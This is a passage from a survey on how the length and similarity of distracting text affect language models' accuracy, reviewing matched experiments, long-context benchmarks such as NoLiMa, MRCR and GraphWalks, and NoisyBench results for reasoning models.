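Random documents left GPT-5-mini's score close to its original 76.3%, while hard negatives lowered it more. This difference is statistically significant over both context sizes (*p* = 0.016). But even the larger content effect, 4.1 points, is only 11 questions. Luo and colleagues call the result directional, meaning they trust its direction more than its size.

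They also conclude that topic similarity, rather than length, drives the decline. Their results support this only for GPT-5-mini. For Gemini and Grok, the length effect was at least as large as the content effect in every comparison, although most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

With two added documents, the hard-negative contexts were somewhat longer than the random ones, with medians of about 278,000 and 251,000 characters. This difference probably matters little for GPT-5-mini, because adding the first 135,000 characters of random documents had not hurt its performance.

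Hard negatives may also have made some questions unclear, which would be a more serious problem. People wrote the questions about one document at a time, so a question about "the report" may not identify the right one when the context contains three reports on the same subject. The researchers checked whether a hard negative gave away the answer, but that check would not catch a question that fits two documents.

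### How much the first hard negatives matter

Real search results usually mix hard negatives with less relevant text. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the proportion of hard negatives while keeping the length fixed. The researchers hid a gold passage among distractor passages of 100 to 150 tokens, in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The hard negatives came from a Wikipedia search, and GPT-4o-mini removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a few simple statements, such as "The grass is green", repeated.

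With 128,000 tokens of random passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.5% of a sample from Natural Questions correctly. When hard negatives replaced a tenth of the filler, it scored 66.0%. When they replaced all of it, it scored 62.5%. Gao and colleagues summarise this pattern with the drop ratio:

drop ratio = (*A*<sub>0%</sub> − *A*<sub>10%</sub>) / (*A*<sub>0%</sub> − *A*<sub>100%</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>10%</sub> is accuracy when a tenth of the distractors are hard negatives. If every hard negative did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Llama, it is 16.5/20, or about 0.83, with random passages as the filler and 0.58 with the repeated statements. For the larger and newer Qwen3-Next-80B, it is 0.63 with random passages and 0.50 with the repeated statements. The proposed explanation is the way models divide attention among passages, which a later section covers.

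But a tenth of this context is a lot of misleading text. A 128,000-token context holds roughly a thousand passages, so a tenth is about a hundred hard negatives. Replacing 1% of the passages, or about ten, lowered Llama's accuracy by 6 points. In a 4,000-token context, where replacing every passage adds only about thirty hard negatives, accuracy fell by just 3.5 points.

Memory may also contribute to the levelling off. The questions are about facts in Wikipedia, and models can answer many of them without any passage. Once hard negatives have made models miss most of the questions that require the gold passage, adding more can't lower the score much further. Testing the models without the gold passage would show how low the score can fall.

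*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with hidden codes. With 50 distractors in every context, accuracy stayed between 7% and 13% as the number of highly confusable decoys rose sevenfold, so the first few caused most of the damage. Moderately similar distractors, such as a "backup code" in the same format, did not lower accuracy.

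### One experiment, two answers

The scores published by Gao and colleagues also allow a direct comparison of the length and content effects. In the next table, the length effect is the loss when filler expands the context from 4,000 tokens, the shortest length, to 128,000. The content effect is the further loss when hard negatives replace all the filler at 128,000 tokens. Both are in percentage points.

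| Model | Questions | Length effect, random passages | Content effect, random passages | Length effect, repeated statements | Content effect, repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 6.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 31.0 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 34.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 46.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 50.0 |
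| Qwen3-Next-80B | Natural Questions | 2.5 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | HotpotQA | 16.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA, random passages harmed Llama and Qwen3-Next about as much as hard negatives. Using random passages as the neutral filler would therefore suggest that length explains nearly all of the harm. With the repeated statements as filler instead, the same models show a content effect of more than 20 points. Both calculations are correct, but random Wikipedia passages may not be neutral, since they contain names, dates and places that a model might confuse with the evidence. This confusion may be especially likely on multi-hop questions because the model has to find two passages rather than one.

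This means filler can be more or less random. To report the effect of length or of misleading content fairly, researchers have to specify the filler they used, and ideally give results for two kinds.

### Taking the distractors out again

Removing text raises the same difficulty as adding it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that removing text carelessly can produce badly misleading results. Arjmandi used BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts, such as who went to which room, through text from old books. Arjmandi shortened each context to a quarter of its length, either by cutting out the middle or by cutting only the book text and keeping every fact.

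| Model | Full context | Middle removed | Only distractors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

The full-context column comes from the runs that removed the middle. A second set of full-context runs gave scores within about a point of these.

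Cutting the middle of the input kept all the facts needed to answer in only 0.8% of items, so that test mostly measured whether models can answer without the evidence. Cutting only distractors helped Haiku and Sonnet but made no significant difference to Opus or GPT-5.5. On two other benchmarks, GraphWalks and MRCR, cutting the middle also did more harm than cutting distractors.

Removing distractors changes both the length and the content of the context, so the gain in accuracy generally reflects both. In BABILong the removed text is unrelated prose, so most of the gain comes from the shorter length. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, which accepts only an exact answer on the first line. A model that answers more briefly when the context is shorter would score higher without reasoning any better.

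Arjmandi suggests that Opus did not improve because it was already at its ceiling. That fits the one-fact questions, where Opus scored nearly 100%, but not the two-fact questions, where it scored 90% with no book text and 40% with a 32,000-token context. When that context was cut to 8,000 tokens, Opus scored 35%, so the remaining quarter of the context was apparently enough to cause the whole loss. Each of these scores is based on only 20 items.

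Gao and colleagues tested whether it matters which distractors a filter removes. They started with two contexts of 131,000 tokens, one with 80% hard negatives and the other with 20%. They gradually removed hard negatives from the first and random passages from the second. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard negatives gave a clear advantage only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the first context and 97% of the second.

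The run that removed random passages is good evidence for a length effect, because the context kept the same hard negatives, about 26,000 tokens of them, throughout. The paper also reports an experiment that shortened contexts while holding the proportion of hard negatives at 20%, 50% or 80%, and attributes the improvement to length. That experiment is less conclusive because, at a constant 20%, shortening the context to 27,000 tokens also removes about four fifths of the hard negatives.

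### Why the studies disagree

Across the studies, stronger models usually lose less, and hard negatives can do more harm than their added length alone would. The results differ on how much harm random text does. Du and colleagues report losses of 12 to 85 points for Llama at 30,000 tokens, whereas Liu and Luo and colleagues found little or no loss for most of their models.

Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B. On Natural Questions, it scored 88.5% with 4,000 tokens of random passages and 90.0% with 32,000, although the same model lost 24 points on MMLU at a similar length.

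Part of the disagreement comes from how long the input is at the start of each experiment. Llama lost most of its points on MMLU within the first 7,500 tokens of essays. Half the questions in *MUDDLE* come with a source document of 35 pages or more before the researchers add anything, so the original score would already include a loss of this kind. But on HumanEval, Llama lost another 27.5 points between 7,500 and 30,000 tokens, so the difference in starting length doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

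The tasks probably matter more. In Natural Questions and the hidden-code tests, a model has to find an answer and repeat it. The problems used by Du and colleagues require it to calculate, write a program or apply knowledge, and *Reasoning Shift* found its losses on difficult science and mathematics. Length may hurt a model less when it only has to find an answer than when it has to work one out. *MUDDLE* could test this, because about half its questions require finding a stated fact and half require combining information, but Luo and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two types.

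The amount of added text also matters. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports little change when noise lengthened the average item in a batch from 136 to 326 tokens. That is a much smaller addition than 30,000 tokens of essays.

The effect of content also varies by task. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), more similar distractors lowered average accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics and from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task.

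Finally, some studies use distractors that are not hard negatives in the sense used here. Liu filled contexts with statements in the same form as the evidence, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more. But many of these statements gave a different code for the same river. Contexts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing showed which code was right, so a careful person would also fail. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens that happened to contain no contradictions, the five models answered at least 97% of questions correctly. All the longer contexts contained contradictions, so the experiment can't show how much similar but compatible statements reduce accuracy at those lengths.

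### What each kind of loss says about reasoning

Blank space contains no words that match the question and no wrong answer to choose, so it cannot mislead a model that matches words or prefers a familiar cause. A drop in accuracy caused by blank space is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. A model that stops solving a problem when spaces are added has still failed to reason reliably, but we learn little from this about how it solved the short version.

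Length could still push a model towards shortcuts. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama scored 39.0% on MMLU, the same as a trained classifier given only the options. The match may be a coincidence. Testing Llama with the essays and options but no problem description would show whether it was still using the problem at all.

A content effect is better evidence of a shortcut, provided that the hard negatives don't contradict the gold passage or make the question ambiguous. Even then, a model might fail because many similar passages make the right one hard to find, rather than because it relies on matching words. The wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. If a model attributes the flood at Marn to the dam gate that failed in Osk, it has taken its answer from a distractor. If it answers that the documents don't give a cause, it probably missed the weather report. Jiang and Bansal counted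 the answers taken from their false passages, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report such a count, so their content effects could include both kinds of failure.

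## Long-context benchmarks and the scores of current models

Developers who advertise that a model can handle a million tokens usually support the claim with public benchmarks rather than matched experiments on length and content. Since 2023, as models have become better at finding the evidence, researchers have built benchmarks in which the surrounding text looks more and more like that evidence.

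### From one odd sentence to a question with no matching words

Greg Kamradt released the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, at various depths in a long text, and the model has to report what the sentence says. For example, the tester might put a sentence about three days of rain flooding Marn in the middle of a book of essays on start-up companies, then ask what flooded Marn. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find. A model can look for the word "Marn" or for the sentence that doesn't belong, and the surrounding text contains no plausible wrong answer.

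Accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in the context. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. The models used that document less reliably when it was in the middle of the context than when it was at either end. A benchmark that always puts the evidence near the end would therefore overstate how well a model uses its whole context.

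In 2024, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues built RULER, which made the needle less conspicuous. In some tasks, the text contains many sentences of the same form, each giving a number for a different name, and the model has to return the number for a particular name. Other tasks add distractor passages to questions from older datasets such as HotpotQA. But the question still repeats the needle's key word, so a model can still find the needle by matching words.

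NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", prevents models from finding the needle by matching words from the question. In an example that *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) reproduces, the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A search for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder version could replace Dresden in the question with Saxony, the German state that contains it.

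The table gives the accuracy that *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER.

| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
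| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

On RULER the two models are hard to tell apart. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, one scores four times as high as the other.

Some of these failures may come from missing knowledge, so they don't show that the models only match words. A small model may not know where the Semper Opera House is, and both models already fail most questions at 4,000 tokens. But missing knowledge can't explain all the failures. When the same researchers changed how the models encode the positions of words, depending on the question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. This change adds no knowledge of geography, so in many of the failed items the model probably had the knowledge and didn't apply it to the right sentence. Modarressi and colleagues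 saw something similar in GPT-4o, which answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with 32,000 tokens.

NoLiMa still allows a looser kind of matching. If the sentence about Yuki is the only one in the book that links anyone to a German landmark, a model can choose it on a vague association with Dresden. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes the test stricter by requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, in texts of up to a million characters. Some versions add a second needle that agrees with general knowledge, and others add one that contradicts it. For the opera house, the second needle might place the building in Dresden or, falsely, in Hamburg. This would reveal whether a model answers from memory.

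### Eight requests for the same poem

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, repeats the matching words instead of hiding them, so that they no longer identify the answer. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks an assistant for many short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one of the identical requests. The following invented item has the same structure as those in the version with eight identical requests.

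| Request in the conversation | Times it occurs | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about rivers | 8 | The fifth poem is the right answer, and the other seven are hard negatives |
| Write a news report about rivers | 6 | Same topic, different form |
| Write a poem about bridges | 5 | Same form, different topic |
| Write a letter about a lost umbrella | 3 | Neither |

At the end of an MRCR conversation, the model has to reproduce, for example, the fifth poem about rivers, preceded by a code of ten random characters. Word overlap narrows the choice to eight poems but doesn't identify the fifth. Always choosing the latest poem works only when the question asks for the eighth. The answer exists only in this conversation, so the model can't recall it from training. The model has to count the requests, which it can do without understanding the poems. MRCR is therefore a demanding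 test of finding the right text, but not of drawing conclusions from it.

The scoring is more lenient than it sounds. A program compares the model's text with the right one, character by character. If *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches, and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts, then

score = 2*M* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that omits one verse still gets most of the credit, and one that returns the wrong poem may get a little credit. An average of 74% therefore doesn't mean that the model found the right poem in 74% of conversations. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would average at least 12.5%.

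### Following links in a long list

In GraphWalks, the input is a list of links between nodes, which have meaningless names. In the main task the model starts from a given node and has to find those it can reach in a given number of steps, a procedure that programmers call breadth-first search, or BFS. A tiny invented item might ask which nodes are exactly two steps from K:

| Link | Role in the test |
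|---|---|
| K → M | First step |
| M → P | Second step, so P is right |
| M → S | Second step, so S is right |
| R → K | Names K but points the wrong way |
| P → T | Would be a third step |
| T → R | Irrelevant |

The answer is P and S. A model that gathers every link containing K will find M and R, which are both wrong, because the links that give the answer don't contain K. Background knowledge doesn't help either, because it doesn't make any node more likely than another. The scoring uses the F1 formula from the multi-hop tests, applied to nodes instead of words, so a model that answers P, S and R gets 0.8.

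GraphWalks also has a simpler task, called Parents, in which the model has to list the nodes that point to a given node. Every relevant link contains the given node's name, so the model can find candidate links by matching that name and then only has to check which way they point.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, scored 97.5 on Parents with a million tokens of links and 79.4 on BFS at the same length, according to Agentpedia, a website that summarised the model's system card. The model can evidently find individual links in a list that long, so it loses most of its points on BFS because it has to chain them together. Few other published long-context scores separate finding evidence from using it.

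GraphWalks doesn't test whether a model can judge relevance. A link is relevant if it starts from a node the model has reached, whereas someone reading about the flood at Marn has to decide whether forty years of warming counts as a cause.

### Questions that need the whole text

The tests above all contain a little evidence and much more irrelevant text. Oolong, a 2025 benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, has no distractors, because every item in the input counts towards the answer. For example, the model might have to work out which category is the most common in a long list, which it can't do by finding a single sentence.

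A model could still use a different shortcut, though, and do well on questions about the most and least common category by sampling a quarter of the list. When Arjmandi removed three quarters of the text and recalculated the answers to these questions, 73% still matched the originals. Even with nothing removed, only 94% of the recalculated answers matched Oolong's own, perhaps because of ties. Sampling would be less effective on questions that ask for an exact count.

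LongBench v2 (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to ordinary work. It has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on documents, code and other texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Random guessing would score 25%. Experts with a search function and fifteen minutes per question scored 53.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%. The problems with choices-only accuracy apply here too, and models may have seen some of the texts in training.

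*One Thousand and One Pairs* addresses the first of these problems with pairs of claims about a novel, one true and one false, written by people who had read it. The two claims differ as little as possible, so the wording gives almost no clue to which is true, and a model that accepts whatever sounds plausible will tend to accept both. The method resembles Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions, except that here the book stays the same and the claim changes.

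### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the synthetic tests have risen very quickly. When OpenAI introduced GraphWalks with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the model scored 19% on BFS problems with more than 128,000 tokens. By the spring of 2026, LLM Stats' leaderboard for that part of the test, *Graphwalks BFS &gt;128k*, listed GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%.

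Aigazine, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR at a million tokens, while earlier Claude models scored about 18.5%. If both figures are for eight identical requests, the earlier models did little better than choosing among the eight poems at random. According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the newer Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering and vision but did worse at finding several needles in long contexts.

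The next table shows later results at two lengths. The MRCR scores are for the version with eight identical requests and come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The GraphWalks scores come from Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's system card, and jc-aiwiki lists the same figures for a million tokens.

| Test | Model | Shorter context | Longer context | Loss (points) |
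|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) | 17.7 |
| MRCR | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256,000–512,000) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) | 3.7 |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) | 17.8 |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores at the ceiling of MRCR up to 512,000 tokens and close to it beyond that. Parents is close to its ceiling too. BFS still had room for improvement in mid-2026, when even Mythos 5's score fell substantially between 256,000 and a million tokens. Accuracy now falls at much longer lengths than it did for GPT-4o, which lost thirty points within 32,000 tokens. However, that result was on NoLiMa, where the model has to infer the connection between the question and the relevant text, so a model that has mastered MRCR could still have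 trouble with NoLiMa.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable than those within one developer's models. OpenAI reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort, while the Mythos 5 scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort. OpenAI's table also has no MRCR results for Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic has given these tests less prominence. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026, compares the model with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on more than a dozen tests, mostly of practical work, but not on MRCR or GraphWalks. The *System Card* (2026) for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, lists only ProgramBench under "Long context". One possible reason is that scores are nearly perfect, and a test that every strong model passes can't rank them. Another is that long tasks no longer have to fit into one context. In OpenAI's coding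 tool Codex, for instance, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier contexts, so its success on a long project depends partly on what it looks up.

### Why one score for each length is not enough

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 17.7 points on MRCR when the conversations grew beyond 512,000 tokens. The number of identical requests stayed at eight, so an increase in those didn't cause the drop. But longer conversations also contain more partial matches, such as news reports about rivers and poems about bridges, so the score doesn't show whether the length or these partial matches caused it. In GraphWalks, a longer list may also describe a larger graph with more nodes to find, which would make the search harder.

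Arjmandi shortened GraphWalks inputs, which had a median length of about 68,000 tokens, by removing three quarters of each one, taking out only links that could not affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 70% to 66% and GPT-5.5 from 66% to 70%, but neither change was statistically significant. The irrelevant links therefore explain little of the roughly 30 points the models lost, unless the links that remained were enough to cause all the errors. The models may have made mistakes in following the links or reached the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

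On MRCR, Arjmandi kept all the identical requests and their answers but removed other parts of the conversation. Sonnet's score fell by 11 points, which Arjmandi attributes to the missing context. Opus lost 6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20, but with 50 conversations neither change was significant. These results don't measure the harm done by the seven wrong poems, because every version included them. Deleting them would make a request for "the fifth poem about rivers" meaningless.

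A test could replace the seven other poems about rivers with poems of the same length about seven different subjects, and ask the model to reproduce the only one left about rivers. Since the length would stay the same, any difference in accuracy would come from the near-identical requests and the need to count them. Giving the model the eight original poems in a short conversation would show how much accuracy it loses to counting alone.

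In a comparison on NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) combined the passage containing the needle with either passages that a search had ranked as relevant or the same number of random ones. The relevant-looking passages lowered the score more, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. So misleading content does harm beyond the length it adds, even on a test designed to avoid matching words between the question and the needle. The usual NoLiMa score for each length would not show this effect.

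A perfect score is easier to interpret than a falling one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on MRCR at up to 512,000 tokens, which shows without a control that neither the length nor the seven wrong poems stopped it from finding the right one. But the MRCR question specifies which poem to return, whereas someone reading twenty flood reports isn't told which one contains the cause. A model with a perfect MRCR score could therefore still attribute the flood at Marn to the dam gate that failed in Osk.

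## Reasoning models under noise, and training against it

A reasoning model's intermediate steps may help it identify that the dam gate failed in Osk and not in Marn, but it may also use those steps on a document unrelated to the question. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published NoisyBench, a benchmark that measures how noise affects such models. They tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets under four conditions: without noise, after random documents, after unrelated chat histories, and after hard negatives.

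The random documents come from a version of HotpotQA, and the chat histories are real conversations between people and chatbots. The retrieval datasets already had hard negatives, which the researchers kept. For the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a long document on the topic of each question. The noise always comes before the question and is usually longer than 12,000 tokens, except in the mathematics dataset.

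The table shows scores without noise and with hard negatives for three of the models on retrieval, mathematics, science and tool use. In the two TauBench datasets, the model acts as a customer-service agent that uses software tools to change orders or flights. The other four datasets cover logic, social bias and models' descriptions of themselves.

| Dataset | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
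|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop questions | 87.3 to 37.4 | 80.0 to 67.2 | 85.0 to 64.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG | Multi-hop questions | 84.0 to 33.0 | 70.0 to 63.3 | 77.0 to 72.4 |
| SealQA | Questions with search results | 65.6 to 64.0 | 60.4 to 41.4 | 60.4 to 37.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 to 83.2 | 76.0 to 41.4 | 93.0 to 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 84.4 to 69.8 | 81.6 to 76.3 | 78.2 to 73.2 |
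| TauBench Retail | Tool use | 74.8 to 25.2 | 63.9 to 26.3 | 67.8 to 25.4 |
| TauBench Airline | Tool use | 52.0 to 44.0 | 53.5 to 38.7 | 49.2 to 34.0 |

Robustness on one task did not predict robustness on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points on MuSiQue but under 5 on AIME, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13 on MuSiQue and 35 on AIME. (DeepSeek-R1's AIME score with hard negatives is identical to its SealQA score, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

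The two random conditions give some idea of how much of the harm came from length. On MuSiQue, random documents lowered Gemini's score by only 2.3 points, so most of the harm from hard negatives must have come from their content. On GPQA Diamond, random documents lowered the score to 72.0, nearly as low as hard negatives did, so most of that loss came simply from the extra text. Unlike the matched experiments on length and content, NoisyBench does not hold length constant across conditions.

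Gemini's loss on MuSiQue is surprisingly large. The false chains that Yun and colleagues wrote for MuSiQue questions lowered the same model's score by only 5 to 8 points. Missing gold passages probably don't explain the loss, because DeepSeek-R1 still answered two thirds of the questions with the same distractors. Gemini may sometimes have declined to answer. The grading instructions have a separate category for such responses, but Lee and colleagues do not report how many there were.

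Refusals can account for an entire drop in accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any documents. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined in all 147 runs. The instructions differed between the two conditions, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that declines because it was told to use only the context has not been confused by the passages.

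### What the scores count

For most datasets, a NoisyBench score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For TauBench, the model has to succeed in all *k* attempts. This difference in scoring makes tool use look more fragile than mathematics, even if noise affects single attempts equally. Suppose noise lowers the chance of success per attempt from 90% to 70%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts stays above 99.9%, but the chance of four successes in a row falls from 66% to 24%.

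Lee and colleagues set *k* to 8 for datasets that don't specify a value. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, eight independent random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time. Every model scored below 90% even without noise, so these scores probably come from fewer attempts.

The averages need similar care. The paper's most striking figure is a drop of 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, from 32.4 without noise to 6.3 with hard negatives. These are harmonic means. For *n* scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>,

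*H* = *n* / (1/*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/*x*<sub>n</sub>)

A harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score can reduce it sharply. With hard negatives, the small model scored 0.8 on TauBench Retail, which contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 to a sum of 1.74, while the other ten scores together contribute 0.49. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. For the other six models, the harmonic mean fell by 30 to 44% with hard negatives.

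### Whether the hard negatives state a false answer

A model that follows a false document may be trusting the wrong source rather than reading carelessly. To avoid this problem, Lee and colleagues instructed Gemini to write documents that were on topic and plausible but would not change the right answer or make another one correct. Two automatic checks then removed 2.7% of the items.

These checks seem better suited to answer options than to documents. The instructions define a distractor as an "incorrect option", and one criterion is that it should be of the same type as the right answer, such as a date, which a long document can't be. The other check is for distractors that contain or imply the right answer, and its instructions require the distractor to be factually false. A document that argues for a wrong answer could pass both checks.

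Some of the printed examples are harmless. One adds details about an airline passenger's loyalty points and an offer of a free bag that the passenger isn't sure applies. Others support a wrong answer. A question from the dataset on social bias asks which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the intended answer is "not enough information". With the distractor added, the model chose one of them, Noor, and its reasoning refers to a story in which she listens to her husband and accepts his view. The story is poor evidence of strict obedience, but it gave the model a reason to choose Noor that the original question lacked.

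The hard negatives in the retrieval datasets vary too, and at least one contains good evidence as well as a misleading claim. For a SealQA question about who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often, the text printed as a distractor includes fans' comments that Taylor Swift now holds the record with four wins, but also an encyclopedia passage that names an audio engineer, Serban Ghenea, with five.

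Contradiction matters less in mathematics, because a model can work out the answer without a document. The AIME results are therefore easier to interpret than the science results, for which Lee and colleagues describe the distractors as "conflicting" in one place and irrelevant in another.

### Longer reasoning with distractors

To see whether more reasoning helps, Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times, ranked the answers by length, and compared accuracy at each rank. Without noise, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and TauBench Retail, but with hard negatives they were less accurate on every dataset tested.

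Ranking the answers within each question keeps hard questions, which attract both long reasoning and errors, from creating this pattern. The pattern still doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already failing to find the answer. In one printed trace, the question is which city is the highest in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model soon identified the state as Texas. It then went through passages on Tennessee, New York and Lake Superior, considered the right answer, Fort Davis, and chose Austin because Dell has its headquarters there.

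The method comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who also ran a version in which they set the reasoning length themselves. They added distractors to very easy questions. For example, a prompt might mention an apple and an orange, include up to five statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are (always two).

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, whether the model or the researchers set the length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only when the model chose the length. For DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of confusion than its cause. Claude's result is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, although the researchers lengthened its reasoning partly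 with words such as "ultrathink", which may suggest that a simple question has a catch.

OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the probability statements. With fragments of computer code as distractors, its accuracy rose when the researchers set it to reason for longer. The kind of distractor also matters, as Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to school problems.

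In one of their experiments, distractors even helped. The researchers reworded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. Their version states this chance for a room of *n* people and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding unrelated puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, and this raised o3's accuracy in the runs where the researchers set the length of its reasoning. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the models were answering a familiar question instead of the one they were asked.

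Another test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small open models on 6,828 school science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote background statements of about 35 tokens for each question. Some were helpful, some were on topic but irrelevant, and some contradicted the lesson the question came from.

| Statements added | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Hunyuan-7B, reasoning off | Hunyuan-7B, reasoning on |
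|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2% | 94.9% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Two misleading | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm of misleading information. Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B did lose more points with reasoning on, but they also started from higher scores. The misleading information mostly removed the benefit of reasoning. Qwen3-8B was still more accurate with reasoning than without it in every condition, and Hunyuan-7B did slightly worse with it only when both statements were misleading.

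The irrelevant statements would count as hard negatives here, yet they lowered the reasoning models' scores by less than 2 points. The misleading statements lowered them by about 20. One misleading statement defines a paradox as an exaggeration, in a question that asks the model to identify a paradox. A model can reason well and still get the answer wrong because it trusts this false definition, which is offered as background.

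### Noise that makes models reason less

*Reasoning Shift* found nearly the opposite pattern, in which irrelevant text shortened the reasoning. The largest reduction was 74%, when an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on science questions from 12,927 tokens to 3,334. The model's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so much of the longer reasoning had been unnecessary.

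Most of the reduction in reasoning length came after the model had found an answer. On mathematics problems, a long passage of Shakespeare shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 12% up to its first candidate answer and by 36% after it, where a model usually checks its work. *Reasoning Shift* found that, on olympiad problems, two other models lost accuracy mainly at medium or high difficulty, where checking is more likely to matter.

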